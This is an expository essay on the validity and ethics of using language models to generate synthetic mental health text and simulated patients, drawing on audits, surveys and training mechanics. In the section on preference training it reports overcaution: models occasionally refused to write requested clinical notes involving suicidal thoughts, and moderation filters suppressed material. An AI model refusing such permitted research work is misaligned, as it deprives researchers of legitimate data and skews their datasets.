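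In the notation of the textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, let $f_i$ be the number of times group $i$ uses a word or category and $n_i$ the total number of words the group writes. Let $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_0$ be the same two counts in the background corpus. The log-odds ratio between groups $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta = \log\frac{f_i+\alpha_w}{n_i+\alpha_0-f_i-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{f_j+\alpha_w}{n_j+\alpha_0-f_j-\alpha_w},$$

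and the final score is

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{f_i+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{f_j+\alpha_w}}}.$$

The added counts are called a Dirichlet prior. A score beyond about 1.96 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose women and men each write 20,000 words, and women use money words 240 times and men 300 times. The background corpus has 10,000 words, 100 of them about money. Then $\delta$ is $-0.16$ and $z$ is $-2.2$, so men reliably use money words more often. Suppose men also use a rare word three times, women never use it, and it appears twice in the background corpus. Its $\delta$ is much larger in magnitude, at $-0.92$, but its $z$ is only $-1.1$, so a researcher would ignore it.

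### Where GPT-3 and people differed

HEADROOM matched the human evidence on several group differences. Health and relationships were more common topics for women than for men. School was a strong theme for Asian personas, and Hispanic personas wrote more about finances, school, family and politics. Health was more prominent for Black personas than for personas of any other race, which matches an earlier study of an online support community.

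The synthetic posts also clearly conflicted with research on real people. GPT-3 attributed money worries to men more often, while Aguirre and colleagues linked them to women. GPT-3 associated the pandemic most with Asian personas, although a survey from spring 2020 had found Hispanic Americans badly affected in housing and basic needs. Black personas had more family stress than White ones, the reverse of earlier findings. No post mentioned suicide or self-harm, though real people with depression do. Mori and colleagues suspect that restrictions on the model caused this omission.

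The missing mentions of suicide matter most for health research. GPT-3.5 wrote suicidal posts when Ghanadian and colleagues prompted it to, so the gap is in what a model writes when the prompt doesn't ask for suicidal content. A researcher who used HEADROOM to estimate how often depressed people bring up suicide unprompted would get zero.

The disagreement about money is less certain than it seems. HEADROOM's score for money words was 1.02 in the men's direction, well short of the 1.96 threshold, although the topic model also associated finances with men. The human data have a more serious problem. Aguirre and colleagues took their background counts from a corpus of general American English with hundreds of millions of words. If they added these counts at full size, the corpus would far outweigh the survey, and the scores would partly reflect which group wrote more.

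Suppose women write 30,000 words and men 10,000, and money words make up exactly 1 percent of each group's text and 0.5 percent of a background corpus of 10 million words. The formula gives women a positive score of about 0.3, although the two groups write about money at the same rate. Words about any subject that comes up more in the survey than in ordinary English would lean towards the larger group, and ordinary words would lean towards the smaller one.

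The published scores fit this pattern. The five categories most associated with men are articles, function words, prepositions, social words and "she" or "he" pronouns. The same five rank highest, in the same order, for Black, Hispanic and Asian participants when each group is compared with White participants. Men are unlikely to differ from women in just the way that three ethnic groups differ from White people. In all four comparisons, though, the second group (women or White participants) wrote far more answers. The word "finances" is more associated with women, and with White participants in all three ethnic comparisons, which a difference in the number of answers would also produce.

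GPT-3 may still be wrong about financial strain, since earlier studies also found more of it among women, but the human survey is weak evidence of that error. HEADROOM's groups are equal in size, so this distortion would not affect its scores. An audit is only as good as the human analysis it uses for comparison, because a flaw in that analysis can look like a bias in the model.

### Stereotype or missed truth

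Racism and police violence were prominent in the posts GPT-3 generated for Black personas, especially men, but were not among the topics in the human data. GPT-3 may have been repeating the stereotype that a Black man's distress must be about the police, or its output may reflect a real source of stress that the survey missed.

A subject's absence from the human topics is weak evidence that people did not raise it. The topic model also produced no separate topic for the pandemic, even though two thirds of the answers date from that period and "covid" is among the highest-scoring words in the lists that Aguirre and colleagues published. The same lists contain traces of the 2020 protests. The word "george" is slightly more associated with Black participants than with White ones, and "looting" with men. The scores are tiny, but "george" may refer to George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered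 in May 2020.

Group size also affects how easily a topic model can find subjects that matter mainly to a minority. If one in ten Black participants had written about racism, their answers would make up 22 of 2,607, or less than 1 percent of the collection. The same rate in HEADROOM would produce 78 posts out of 3,120, about three times the share, because a quarter of the personas in this balanced dataset are Black.

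Survey participants also leave things out. They were asked for their single biggest source of stress, so someone who worries about the police but has just lost a job would probably write about the job. Roberts and colleagues note a general concern that open questions capture what people can put into words, which may differ from what they think. Mori and colleagues cite a study that linked hostile police encounters to depressed mood and anxiety among Black and Hispanic Americans, which supports GPT-3's focus on the police.

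The prompt encouraged GPT-3 to write about race. Survey participants reported their race separately, then answered a question that did not mention it. GPT-3 was asked to act like, for example, an African American man, and was given few other details. One of the main keywords in its school topic is "asian", so the posts name the persona's race while describing pressure to succeed. Asian personas also stood out for perfectionism and comparing themselves to others, a familiar stereotype.

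Synthetic posts can exaggerate how common a real concern is. If 10 percent of Black patients would name racism as their main stress, but it is the main stress in 40 percent of the model's posts, the posts are misleading as a group even though each one is believable. The available data cannot show the true proportion, so researchers would have to ask Black patients directly, both with an open question and with one that lists racism among the options.

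An unexplained topic can still be useful as a hypothesis. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes using simulated respondents for exploration, such as generating hypotheses or checking question wording, from using them to replace a human sample or predict how a population will respond. Exploration relies on the model the least. A researcher who saw the topic of racism in HEADROOM could add a question about it to the next patient survey, and a wrong guess would waste only that question.

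### Why the researchers reject supplementing

Mori and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 has some algorithmic fidelity, and that its posts resemble human answers on the most common stressors. But they write that people should not supplement human data with these posts, because doing so could reinforce biases. They intend the posts for studying what language models assume about different groups. They add that nobody can explain why the model attributes a given stressor to a given group. They worry more that a system trained on biased posts could misrepresent minorities or contribute to a misdiagnosis.

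It is consistent to accept synthetic data for audits but not for mixing with human data, because data that only partly matches human answers can be good enough for an audit but harmful in a combined sample. Suppose a researcher interviews 100 women and 100 men, and 35 of the women and 25 of the men name money as their main stress. The researcher then adds 400 generated answers for each gender, but these reverse the pattern, with 25 percent of women and 35 percent of men naming money. The combined figures are 27 percent for women and 33 percent for men, so a clinic that used them to plan financial counseling would direct it to the wrong group. In an audit, the researcher would compare the generated answers with the interviews and find the reversal, and the interviews would still give the right result.

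Agreement on common stressors also does little to help researchers who want to supplement human data, because they need generated text mainly for rare worries and small groups, where HEADROOM's results are either worse or impossible to check. Because the errors have no known explanation, researchers cannot use the results for one group to predict how wrong the model will be about another.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as survey respondents, identifies a related danger. Some models changed their answers when the researchers changed a persona's demographic details, in ways the human data did not support. The paper warns that a team using such respondents to check another system for bias could wrongly certify that system as fair. Mori and colleagues avoid this danger by judging the generated text against human answers.

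### Objections

One objection is that an audit needs human data too. Data that are too scarce for studying a group are also too scarce for checking a model's portrayal of it. With 17 answers from Black patients, a finding that 30 percent name money has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 52 percent, so an audit would miss all but the largest errors. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises the same difficulty with silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers from a model prompted with many people's backgrounds. Researchers will almost certainly need some human data to check these samples, so the paper raises the question of why they would not put their effort into collecting the human data they want.

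This objection is correct about small groups, but it counts even more against supplementing. With only 17 answers, a weak audit leaves the researcher unsure whether the model is accurate, while a supplemented study produces an estimate that looks precise but whose accuracy is unknown. Audits can also reuse existing human data. Aguirre and colleagues analyzed the stress survey for their own purposes, and Mori and colleagues then used the published results to test GPT-3 without recruiting any patients.

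A successful audit does not by itself justify supplementing human data with generated text, because a model that matches people in one setting may not match them in another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an approach called validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model matches people in a related setting and then treat its answers as interchangeable with human ones. *The threat of analytic flexibility* reports that silicon samples that were accurate on one feature of the data were not reliably accurate on others, even for typical respondents, who are probably well represented in the training text. It advises particular caution with vulnerable and hard-to-reach people.

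That reply is strong when the aim is to describe patients but weaker for classifiers, because researchers can test them on real posts, as Kang and colleagues did, and reject those that fail. A complete ban on supplementing would rule out such uses without a clear reason, as long as the real test posts include the groups the classifier will serve.

The most serious objection is that restraint also harms people. Depression classifiers already work worse for people of color, and many languages have little mental health text of any kind. *This human study did not involve human subjects* notes the hope that simulation could provide data on small minorities and other groups that researchers rarely reach. *Style Transfer as Bias Mitigation* (2026) proposes generating Arabic mental health text to reduce gender bias. If researchers refuse to generate data for neglected groups and nobody collects human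 data either, those groups will continue to get software that works less well for them.

In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) cite HEADROOM for the finding that language models can reproduce real patterns of stress but may also reflect biases, yet they generated text anyway. They argue that therapists historically did not routinely record sessions, and that privacy law prevents clinics from sharing the records that exist. They therefore gave language models the questionnaire scores and background details of 2,090 real, anonymized people, with and without major depression. One model played the therapist and another the client. The researchers ran all the models on their own computers because the data's access terms ruled out outside services.

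Trained therapists preferred advice from models that had learned from these conversations to advice from other mental health models. An audit-only rule would have prevented this benefit. But the therapists were judging counseling skills. The criteria for the simulated clients, such as simple language, short replies and pauses for thought, described an ideal session. The evaluation did not test whether clients of different backgrounds talk that way. The conversations may therefore help teach a model to respond with empathy and still be poor evidence about what depressed people say.

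The reply therefore only partly answers the objection for neglected groups. Generated text can reduce a shortage of training examples, but only real test data from the group can show whether the resulting model works. Researchers who have collected such data can also use it to audit the generator. Declining to try generated text has the greatest downside when a team already has this test data. Without it, researchers can only guess whether generated text would benefit the group.

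Audits also go out of date. HEADROOM describes text-davinci-003, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists as shut down on January 4, 2024, before the paper appeared, so nobody can rerun the original prompts on it to check the results. GPT-3's mistakes about money or the pandemic may not appear in current models, whose biases later audits have examined. Researchers can repeat the method on a new model in an afternoon, but only if they keep a set of answers that they know came from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if someone publishes generated answers as equivalent to human ones, later collections of "human" data may include them, and comparing models with people would no longer reveal the models' errors.

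## The case for keeping people in the research

Both positions described so far depend on how closely generated text matches what people say. Mori and colleagues keep their generated posts out of human datasets because the match is only partial, so a better generator would weaken their case. Other writers object to replacing participants even when the generated text is accurate, because they think participants do more than supply answers.

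### Testimony and lived experience

Much of this argument comes from patient and public involvement and engagement (PPIE), the British practice of having patients and the public help shape health research. Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* that treating a chatbot's output as a proxy for lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of a condition or treatment, is a category error. They trace the value researchers now place on such knowledge to the liberation struggles of racial minorities, disabled people and people with psychiatric diagnoses.

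When a patient says that a drug left her numb, her statement is evidence about the drug because the numbness caused her to make it. An LLM generates the same sentence because similar sentences were common in its training text. Both sentences may be true, but if the manufacturer changes the drug, patients' reports will change too, while the LLM will keep describing the old drug until someone retrains it on newer patients' accounts. Accurate generated text depends on earlier testimony, and it can go out of date without any visible sign.

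*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* makes a similar distinction between functional equivalence, where a model's outputs match people's, and mechanistic equivalence, where the same processes produce them. One of the fallacies is treating matching outputs as an explanation of human behavior. Another is essentializing identities, for example by assuming that the label "Hispanic woman" determines what a person thinks. The other four are equating word prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, attributing human qualities to it, and substituting its data for human evidence. According to the paper, engineers can fix some of a model's limits but others are conceptual. Researchers can still use models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses, it concludes, provided they validate the output against human data.

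For some research, the source of an answer matters little. If a researcher only wants to know what share of patients worry about money, a model that reliably gave the right share would be enough. Medicine also depends on second-hand accounts, such as clinicians' notes and relatives' reports. The argument from testimony is much stronger for qualitative research, which quotes patients so that readers can hear from them. A generated quotation attributed to a depressed Latino man presents words nobody said as somebody's experience. Lammons and colleagues advise anyone planning to use such a quotation as an insight to ask a patient instead.

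### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "epistemic injustice" to mean a wrong done to people as knowers. In its best-known form, testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when a doctor discounts a Black woman's report of pain. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) extends the idea to language models, which can amplify such prejudice. With simulated participants, researchers may also ask a group nothing and record a model's version of its views instead. That version may be systematically wrong, as *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) warns.

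*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a paper by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compared the responses of 193 human annotators and five open-source models in a study of stereotypes about 50 groups, each defined by overlapping identities. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively.

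The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of ratings would have to move to match another. For ratings on a whole-number scale, it is

$$W = \sum_k |F(k) - G(k)|,$$

where $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the shares of human and model ratings at or below $k$. Suppose half the annotators rate a group 2 for warmth and half rate it 4, while the model always answers 3. The averages are equal, but $W$ is 1, because every rating is one point off. The measure therefore registers lost variety as well as a shifted average.

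The mean distance between people and models was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which the researchers took from differences between traits within the human ratings. They also introduced a Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares how well a model matches people's responses about different subgroups, and judged the ratio by the four-fifths threshold, a rule of thumb from American employment discrimination law. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

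These ratings record what people were willing to tell researchers about a group. Annotators may have hidden some prejudice, so the models could be closer than the ratings to what people privately think, but they would still be poor substitutes for people in a study that relies on stated answers. The study also did not ask members of the groups to describe their own lives or illnesses. Its result counts against today's models but would not apply to a later model with equally high fidelity for every group. Lammons and colleagues would still object to using such a model in place of people, because they write that even more accurate chatbots could not replace people with lived experience.

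### People who can contradict researchers

Researchers can learn from interviewees who resist a question. If a third of Black patients decline to answer a question about the police, the refusals are a finding, whereas an LLM persona will usually answer. Lammons and colleagues value involving people in research largely because they push back in this way. Researchers encounter priorities they did not expect and have to defend their assumptions, and patients gain confidence and some influence over work that may affect their care.

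The software that most concerns them is Panelyze, which Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) built to simulate patient panels. Their paper, *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, notes that real panels tend to consist of available, articulate people from majority groups. Panelyze puts census statistics into a prompt, generates personas, and repeats until the panel's make-up is within 10 percent of the census figures. A model then writes a 30-minute discussion of the research proposal, led by a simulated facilitator, and another model scores the proposal out of 100 against British standards for public involvement.

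Steele and colleagues tried a simulated panel on CAPRIE-2, a proposed ten-year heart disease trial. The panel objected that clinic visits would cost working people pay and that "clopidogrel" was a less familiar drug name than "aspirin". The software scored the proposal 79 and marked it down on governance partly because it included no patient advisory group, which in effect was a recommendation to recruit real patients.

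The wage objection is sensible and would help a team that had overlooked it. But the researcher can edit each persona's backstory and set the panel's balance of skeptical, inquisitive and supportive responses, so the panel cannot hold the researcher to account. The census check covers who the personas are, but not whether real people of that description would say the same things, which Steele and colleagues acknowledge still needs testing.

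They say Panelyze prepares researchers for human panels and does not replace them. They also argue that visible, adjustable settings are better than the hidden bias of recruiting whoever can attend a daytime meeting. In their early comparisons, simulated and real panels agreed on key issues, and each raised topics the other had missed. This supports running both, since a team using only the simulated panel would have missed topics that real patients raised.

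Lammons and colleagues doubt that tired, underfunded teams will keep involving real people alongside simulated panels. Universities and health services already press involvement staff to work faster and spend less, and some involvement has become a formality. Lammons and colleagues expect simulated panels to become an "elaborate and compelling route back to tokenism".

### Pressure to recruit neglected groups

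Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, fears a similar effect on recruitment, though she discusses artificial patient records from neural networks trained on real ones rather than text from prompted models. In her example, people from deprived areas make up 15 percent of a population but 0.5 percent of a dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 records, that would be 50 people. Raising their share to 15 percent would take about 1,700 artificial records, or 34 for every real one. The demographic table would then look right, and a funder or reviewer would have no reason to ask why so few deprived patients took part.

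A prompted model makes this easier because it requires no real member of the group. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Health Data* that the temptation is greatest where people are hard to reach and collecting their data is expensive. In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), its guidance on ethics review, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that researchers work with underrepresented communities to collect fuller data instead of relying only on synthetic data to enlarge a dataset.

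Baggio's argument is a prediction about incentives that she does not test, and it assumes that a visible gap in the data creates pressure to close it. The gaps in national health data that Gallon describes have been on record since 1985, so that pressure has evidently been weak. Synthetic records could remove what little pressure exists, but a team that labels them clearly and reports the number of real participants separately would keep the gap visible.

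### Synthetic trust

Readers may also trust the results too much. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data, which arises when people assume the data preserve clinical validity and the diversity of real populations. They attribute it to biases such as preferring automated results to human judgment and accepting data that fit one's expectations.

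Their example is a set of 1,000 artificial records generated from ten Native American patients. If three of the ten have diabetes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If the artificial records keep the same 30 percent rate and an analyst treats them as real people, the interval shrinks to about 27 to 33 percent, even though the data still come from only ten patients.

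Koul and colleagues suggest three tests for synthetic data. The data should diverge from the real distribution by no more than 10 percent, a model's sensitivity should fall by no more than 5 percent in underrepresented groups, and the risk of reidentifying a patient should be at most 1 percent. These tests indicate whether a model deserves trust, not how much people trust it. The sensitivity test also needs real patients from the underrepresented group. With only ten real cases, missing one lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points, so the test cannot detect a 5 percent drop in the small groups where it matters most.

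There is little evidence that professionals overtrust synthetic data. In a survey of 75 biomedical professionals reported in *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists*, 50 preferred real data, 24 had no preference and only one preferred synthetic data. However, 53 of the 75 thought synthetic data could "somewhat" address bias. People who know that data are synthetic seem fairly cautious, so the greater danger probably comes later, when a clinician uses a finished tool without being told what data it was trained on. Koul and colleagues accordingly want developers to disclose the use of synthetic data when they deploy a model.

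Koul and colleagues explicitly exclude text written by language models, whose risks they consider substantially different. Their concern about unwarranted trust still partly applies. A table of invented patients looks like any other table, and a fluent first-person account of despair also encourages belief by the way it is written. Unlike the argument from testimony, this concern no longer applies if the generated data are accurate, because the trust would then be warranted.

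### Consent and ethics review

Synthetic data raises questions of consent for real people, even though an artificial patient cannot give or withhold it. Baggio wants consent both from patients whose records train a model and from those whose care depends on the resulting system. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* notes that the first group may never have agreed to having their records used for training. According to WHO, some see no legal need for consent because the output is not a copy of anyone's record, while others point out that the training data may identify people and that anonymization can fail.

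Prompted synthetic text originates with the people whose writing trained the language model. Someone who described a breakdown on a forum for fellow sufferers did not agree to have that post used to simulate a depressed person in research. Unlike an interviewee, who can usually withdraw from a study, a forum user has no practical way to withdraw a post from a trained model.

Ethics committees have mostly dealt with data from patient records. In September 2025, *Nature* reported that universities were allowing AI-generated medical data to bypass the usual ethics review. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, uses MDClone, software that computes an artificial dataset from the electronic health records of real patients. According to the university's training announcement, *MDClone 101*, researchers may query the system before an institutional review board, the US equivalent of an ethics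 committee, has approved their study. The university reasons that the artificial data contain no protected health information, so using them is not research on human participants.

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human subjects research, applies when investigators interact with living people or use private information that identifies them. Susser and colleagues consider it unclear whether making or using synthetic data falls under the rule. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge* describes a stricter approach among data protection regulators, who presume that output from a model trained on personal data remains personal until developers can show that they have anonymized it effectively.

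None of this was designed for text that a general-purpose model writes from a prompt, but the logic is easy to extend. If a dataset computed from a hospital's own patients needs no review, there is even less reason to review a story written without any patient's record. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, a study of software for searching clinical documents, used notes written by Mistral 7B, and its ethics statement says that it required no board approval because it involved no human subjects. The synthetic discharge letters used in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* began as real letters, and the ethics committee of Ghent University Hospital reviewed and approved the protocol for them. On this pattern, Iglesias and colleagues' reports would need review because their prompts contained real reports, but Jakobsen and colleagues'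 simulated patients would not, because they were generated from diagnostic manuals.

That line makes sense for privacy, but it does little for people whom generated text misrepresents, because they are not participants and none of their data is in the prompt. Under the Common Rule, boards should not even count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. This gives researchers an incentive to generate data instead of collecting it. A researcher who wants to ask 17 Black patients about stress must write an application and consent forms and may wait months, while one who generates 17,000 answers from Black personas can start the same day.

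WHO says that researchers should not use synthetic data to avoid oversight, and that generative models used to produce study data should receive extra scrutiny. Fully reviewing every generated sentence would waste a committee's time, and Susser and colleagues acknowledge the worry that boards would exceed their mission. A narrower rule would cover most of the harm by requiring review when generated text replaces participants and the conclusions are about the people it imitates. Generated notes used to test a search engine would stay exempt. Susser and colleagues also suggest letting affected communities preview proposals, although it can be hard to identify those communities.

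### The costs of asking people

Even some researchers who warn about the risks of generated text support the ethical argument for it, that research burdens people already in distress. Arif Khan and colleagues recognize that simulated participants have ethical benefits in sensitive or potentially harmful studies, and Susser and colleagues call it laudable to correct bias without burdening minority communities. Reducing that burden is a good reason to try out questions on a model first but a weaker reason to stop asking patients, because participation also has benefits. Lammons and colleagues cite evidence that people involved in research report hope, validation and new relationships with others who share their condition.

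Some communities are over-studied because they live near a university or have a rare disease, and they may see little change as a result. If earlier studies already collected the answers researchers need and the original consent allows reuse, researchers can spare these communities another questionnaire without generating synthetic data.

Neglected groups have the opposite problem, and the lack of data about them is itself a harm. If a team rejects a simulated panel on principle but consults no working people either, its trial may schedule visits that they cannot attend. Baggio replies that a false impression of inclusion may be worse than an acknowledged gap. That is plausible when the generated data feed a clinical tool, since a doctor may act on its errors. It is much less plausible when a simulated panel only suggests a question about lost wages, which the team can ask a patient the next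 day.

Lammons and colleagues recommend asking at least one person with lived experience whenever such a person could speak to the question. They also accept AI that helps people take part, such as translation, captions and audio descriptions. A team that cannot afford a panel in Somali might still interview a few Somali speakers using machine translation, with a bilingual colleague to check it. Their answers would be too few to estimate how common a worry is, but they could reveal one that was missing from the LLM-generated responses.

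## How a model's bias enters the health text it writes

Generated text can leave out a worry that many patients have, or dwell on one that few share. A developer trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to give answers that people prefer, and usually adds filters against dangerous content. A researcher then tells the model whom to speak as. Each of these steps can bias the text, and not always in the same direction.

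### Text about a group and text by its members

A model learns about a group from any text that mentions it, whoever the author is. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that online text rarely records its author's identity. A blind woman who posts about her rent has little reason to mention that she is blind, so the model learns nothing about blind people from her post. Text that does mention blindness may come from a sighted relative, doctor or journalist. A model prompted to speak as a blind person will therefore tend to repeat outsiders' descriptions, an error the researchers call misportrayal.

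Depression is a partial exception because people who describe their own depression online identify themselves as depressed, as the Twitter users in the CLPsych corpus did. But few of these posts also mention the writer's race, so a model has far less text from which to learn how depressed Hispanic men write.

Clinical notes have the opposite problem because hospitals keep them private. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) generated British mental health records with two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They think the training text is unlikely to have included real records. The models seem to have relied on research papers, textbooks and psychiatrists' submissions to courts. Some referral letters explained what an SSRI antidepressant is, even though one specialist was writing to another, and some correspondence was addressed to courts.

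### Why the typical answer wins

Wang and colleagues call the second error flattening, which means producing less variety within a group than its real members show. They trace it to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. For language models this is usually cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log q(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is how often the continuation $y$ follows a given passage in the training text and $q(y)$ is the probability the model gives it. The researchers argue that this loss rewards the more likely output and so erases differences within a group.

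Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's distribution $q$ equals the distribution $p$ in its training text. If 30 percent of the relevant texts name money as the main source of stress, the model minimizes its loss by giving money a probability of 30 percent. A model that always answered "money" would have an infinite loss. Training therefore pushes a model to copy the mix of answers in its training text, which may differ from the mix among patients. It can also indirectly obscure what is distinctive about a group. When a model has seen little text about Black women, its best guess will borrow from what it has learned about women in general.

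Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words, can narrow the output further. Most software has a temperature setting $T$, which changes each probability $q_i$ to

$$\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities of three answers from 70, 20 and 10 percent to about 81, 14 and 5 percent. In practice, the software applies temperature to each word or piece of a word, so the effect on whole answers is harder to predict.

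Temperature cannot be the main reason the answers vary so little. Wang and colleagues found little variety even at a temperature of 1. When they raised it to 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### What preference training removes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have human raters or another model compare pairs of its answers, then train it to produce the kind they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is the best-known method. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, this training makes the majority's favorite answer far more common than the majority's size would justify.

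A small example shows why. The training balances a reward $r(y)$ for preferred answers against a penalty for moving away from the original model $q(y)$. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to end a post about depression with hope or with despair, and 60 percent of raters prefer hope. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the reward for hope exceeds the reward for despair by $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The share of hopeful endings is then

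$$\frac{0.6^{1/\beta}}{0.6^{1/\beta}+0.4^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, it is 60 percent, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 98 percent, so a modest preference among raters removes nearly all the despair. The formula has the same form as the one for temperature, but it sharpens the raters' opinions, and a researcher cannot reverse this by changing a setting.

Raters may also favor an answer because it is typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that, among equally correct answers, raters tend to prefer those that were already likely under the original model. The same paper cautions that fine-tuning does not always reduce variety, since some fine-tuned models produce more varied output than their target data.

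*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models with human data on two tasks: matching words to colors and judging how similar two concepts are. Versions with preference training were generally no more varied than their counterparts without it. Only a few models without this training matched human variety, and only on the similarity task. Persona prompts and higher temperatures did not raise variety to human levels. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than personas did, which suggests that personas may be a poor way to represent different patients.

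Color matching has little to do with suicide risk, but nobody would want to censor the answers. The loss of variety on this task therefore suggests that preference training narrows output in general, not only on subjects that developers consider dangerous.

Safety training and filters also remove particular subjects. Sharoff and colleagues instructed their models to write as a psychiatrist and to answer even requests about dangerous activities, but the models occasionally refused when a patient's story included suicidal thoughts. Refusals distort a dataset even if every remaining note is accurate. If 20 of 100 planned notes involve suicidal thoughts and the model refuses five of those, their share of the dataset falls from 20 percent to about 16.

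Filters can also remove what a group says about itself. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who tried writing with language models complained that moderation suppressed material by and about marginalized people. Companies rarely publish their filtering rules, so a researcher may not be able to tell whether a filter removed a subject or the training text lacked it.

### When one identity explains everything

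A persona prompt usually gives the model one or two of the thousands of facts about a person, most of which are irrelevant to any given question. But writers who mention their blindness usually do so because it is relevant to their subject, and a model can carry that connection over to subjects where it isn't. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one answer dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

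When GPT-4 answered as a Black woman, it opened some replies with "Hey girl!", and as a White man, with "Hey buddy". The researchers call this essentializing the identity. Across the four models in the study, answers varied more with the persona's identity than they did when human outsiders imitated the same groups. The HEADROOM posts, in which "asian" became a keyword for school stress, probably show the same effect.

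*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that up to 10.5 percent of the self-descriptions and biographies that models wrote for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other racial groups. Self-descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also varied less and contained more words that set them apart from those of other groups.

### Testing misportrayal and flattening

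Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, to measure both errors. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including four combinations of race and gender. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

In July and August 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, a model whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. They collected 100 answers per identity from each model. One question was "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" Others covered political topics such as healthcare and gun regulation, or asked the models to judge short texts.

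To test for misportrayal, the researchers converted each answer into a vector with Sentence-BERT, software that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then found the nearest member's answer and the nearest outsider's answer to each generated one. If $d$ is the distance between two answers, the comparison amounts to

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{g}\left[\min_{h\,\in\,\text{members}} d(g,h) \;-\; \min_{h\,\in\,\text{outsiders}} d(g,h)\right],$$

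summed over the 100 generated answers $g$. A positive value means that the generated answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more closely. Because there are many reasonable ways to compare texts, the researchers repeated the test with five other measures, which gave 24 comparisons per identity across the four models.

On the question about life in America, the generated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and members of Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The judgments about short texts showed no such effect.

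The result for White people fits the explanation that the bias comes from training text, since White Americans seldom write about being White. It also means that models misportray White people as well as minorities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* similarly found that simulated opinions were furthest from human answers for White personas and closest for Black ones.

Some of the measured misportrayal may come from participants who wrote their answers with a language model. One of the researchers read eight sets of human answers and estimated how many were written this way. For answers about women, the estimate was none of the 100 from women and eight of the 100 from outsiders. For non-binary people, it was two and six. The researchers kept these answers because they found no reliable way to filter them out. Such answers could make the model look closer to outsiders, since generated answers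 tend to resemble each other and the nearest-answer measure needs only one close match. For men, the bias could have run the other way, since more men than outsiders seem to have used a model. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers also barely differed, so being closer to outsiders is a small difference.

The evidence for flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures of variety. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied least. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, for example by how hard life in America sounded, 100 answers from either model tended to cover only three.

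Wizard Vicuna's output was flat too, although its makers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. Preference training therefore cannot be the only cause of flattening. But the model had still been fine-tuned on generated answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of cross-entropy either.

Prompts that used names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to Black people's own than prompts that used the label "a Black man", presumably because authors' names appear with their writing more often than their race does. Names helped less for White personas, and they didn't help in some cases, such as Black men with Llama 2. For researchers who want only a wide range of ideas and don't need to match any group, random personas with a few everyday details produced more variety than personas defined by race or gender on three of the four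 models.

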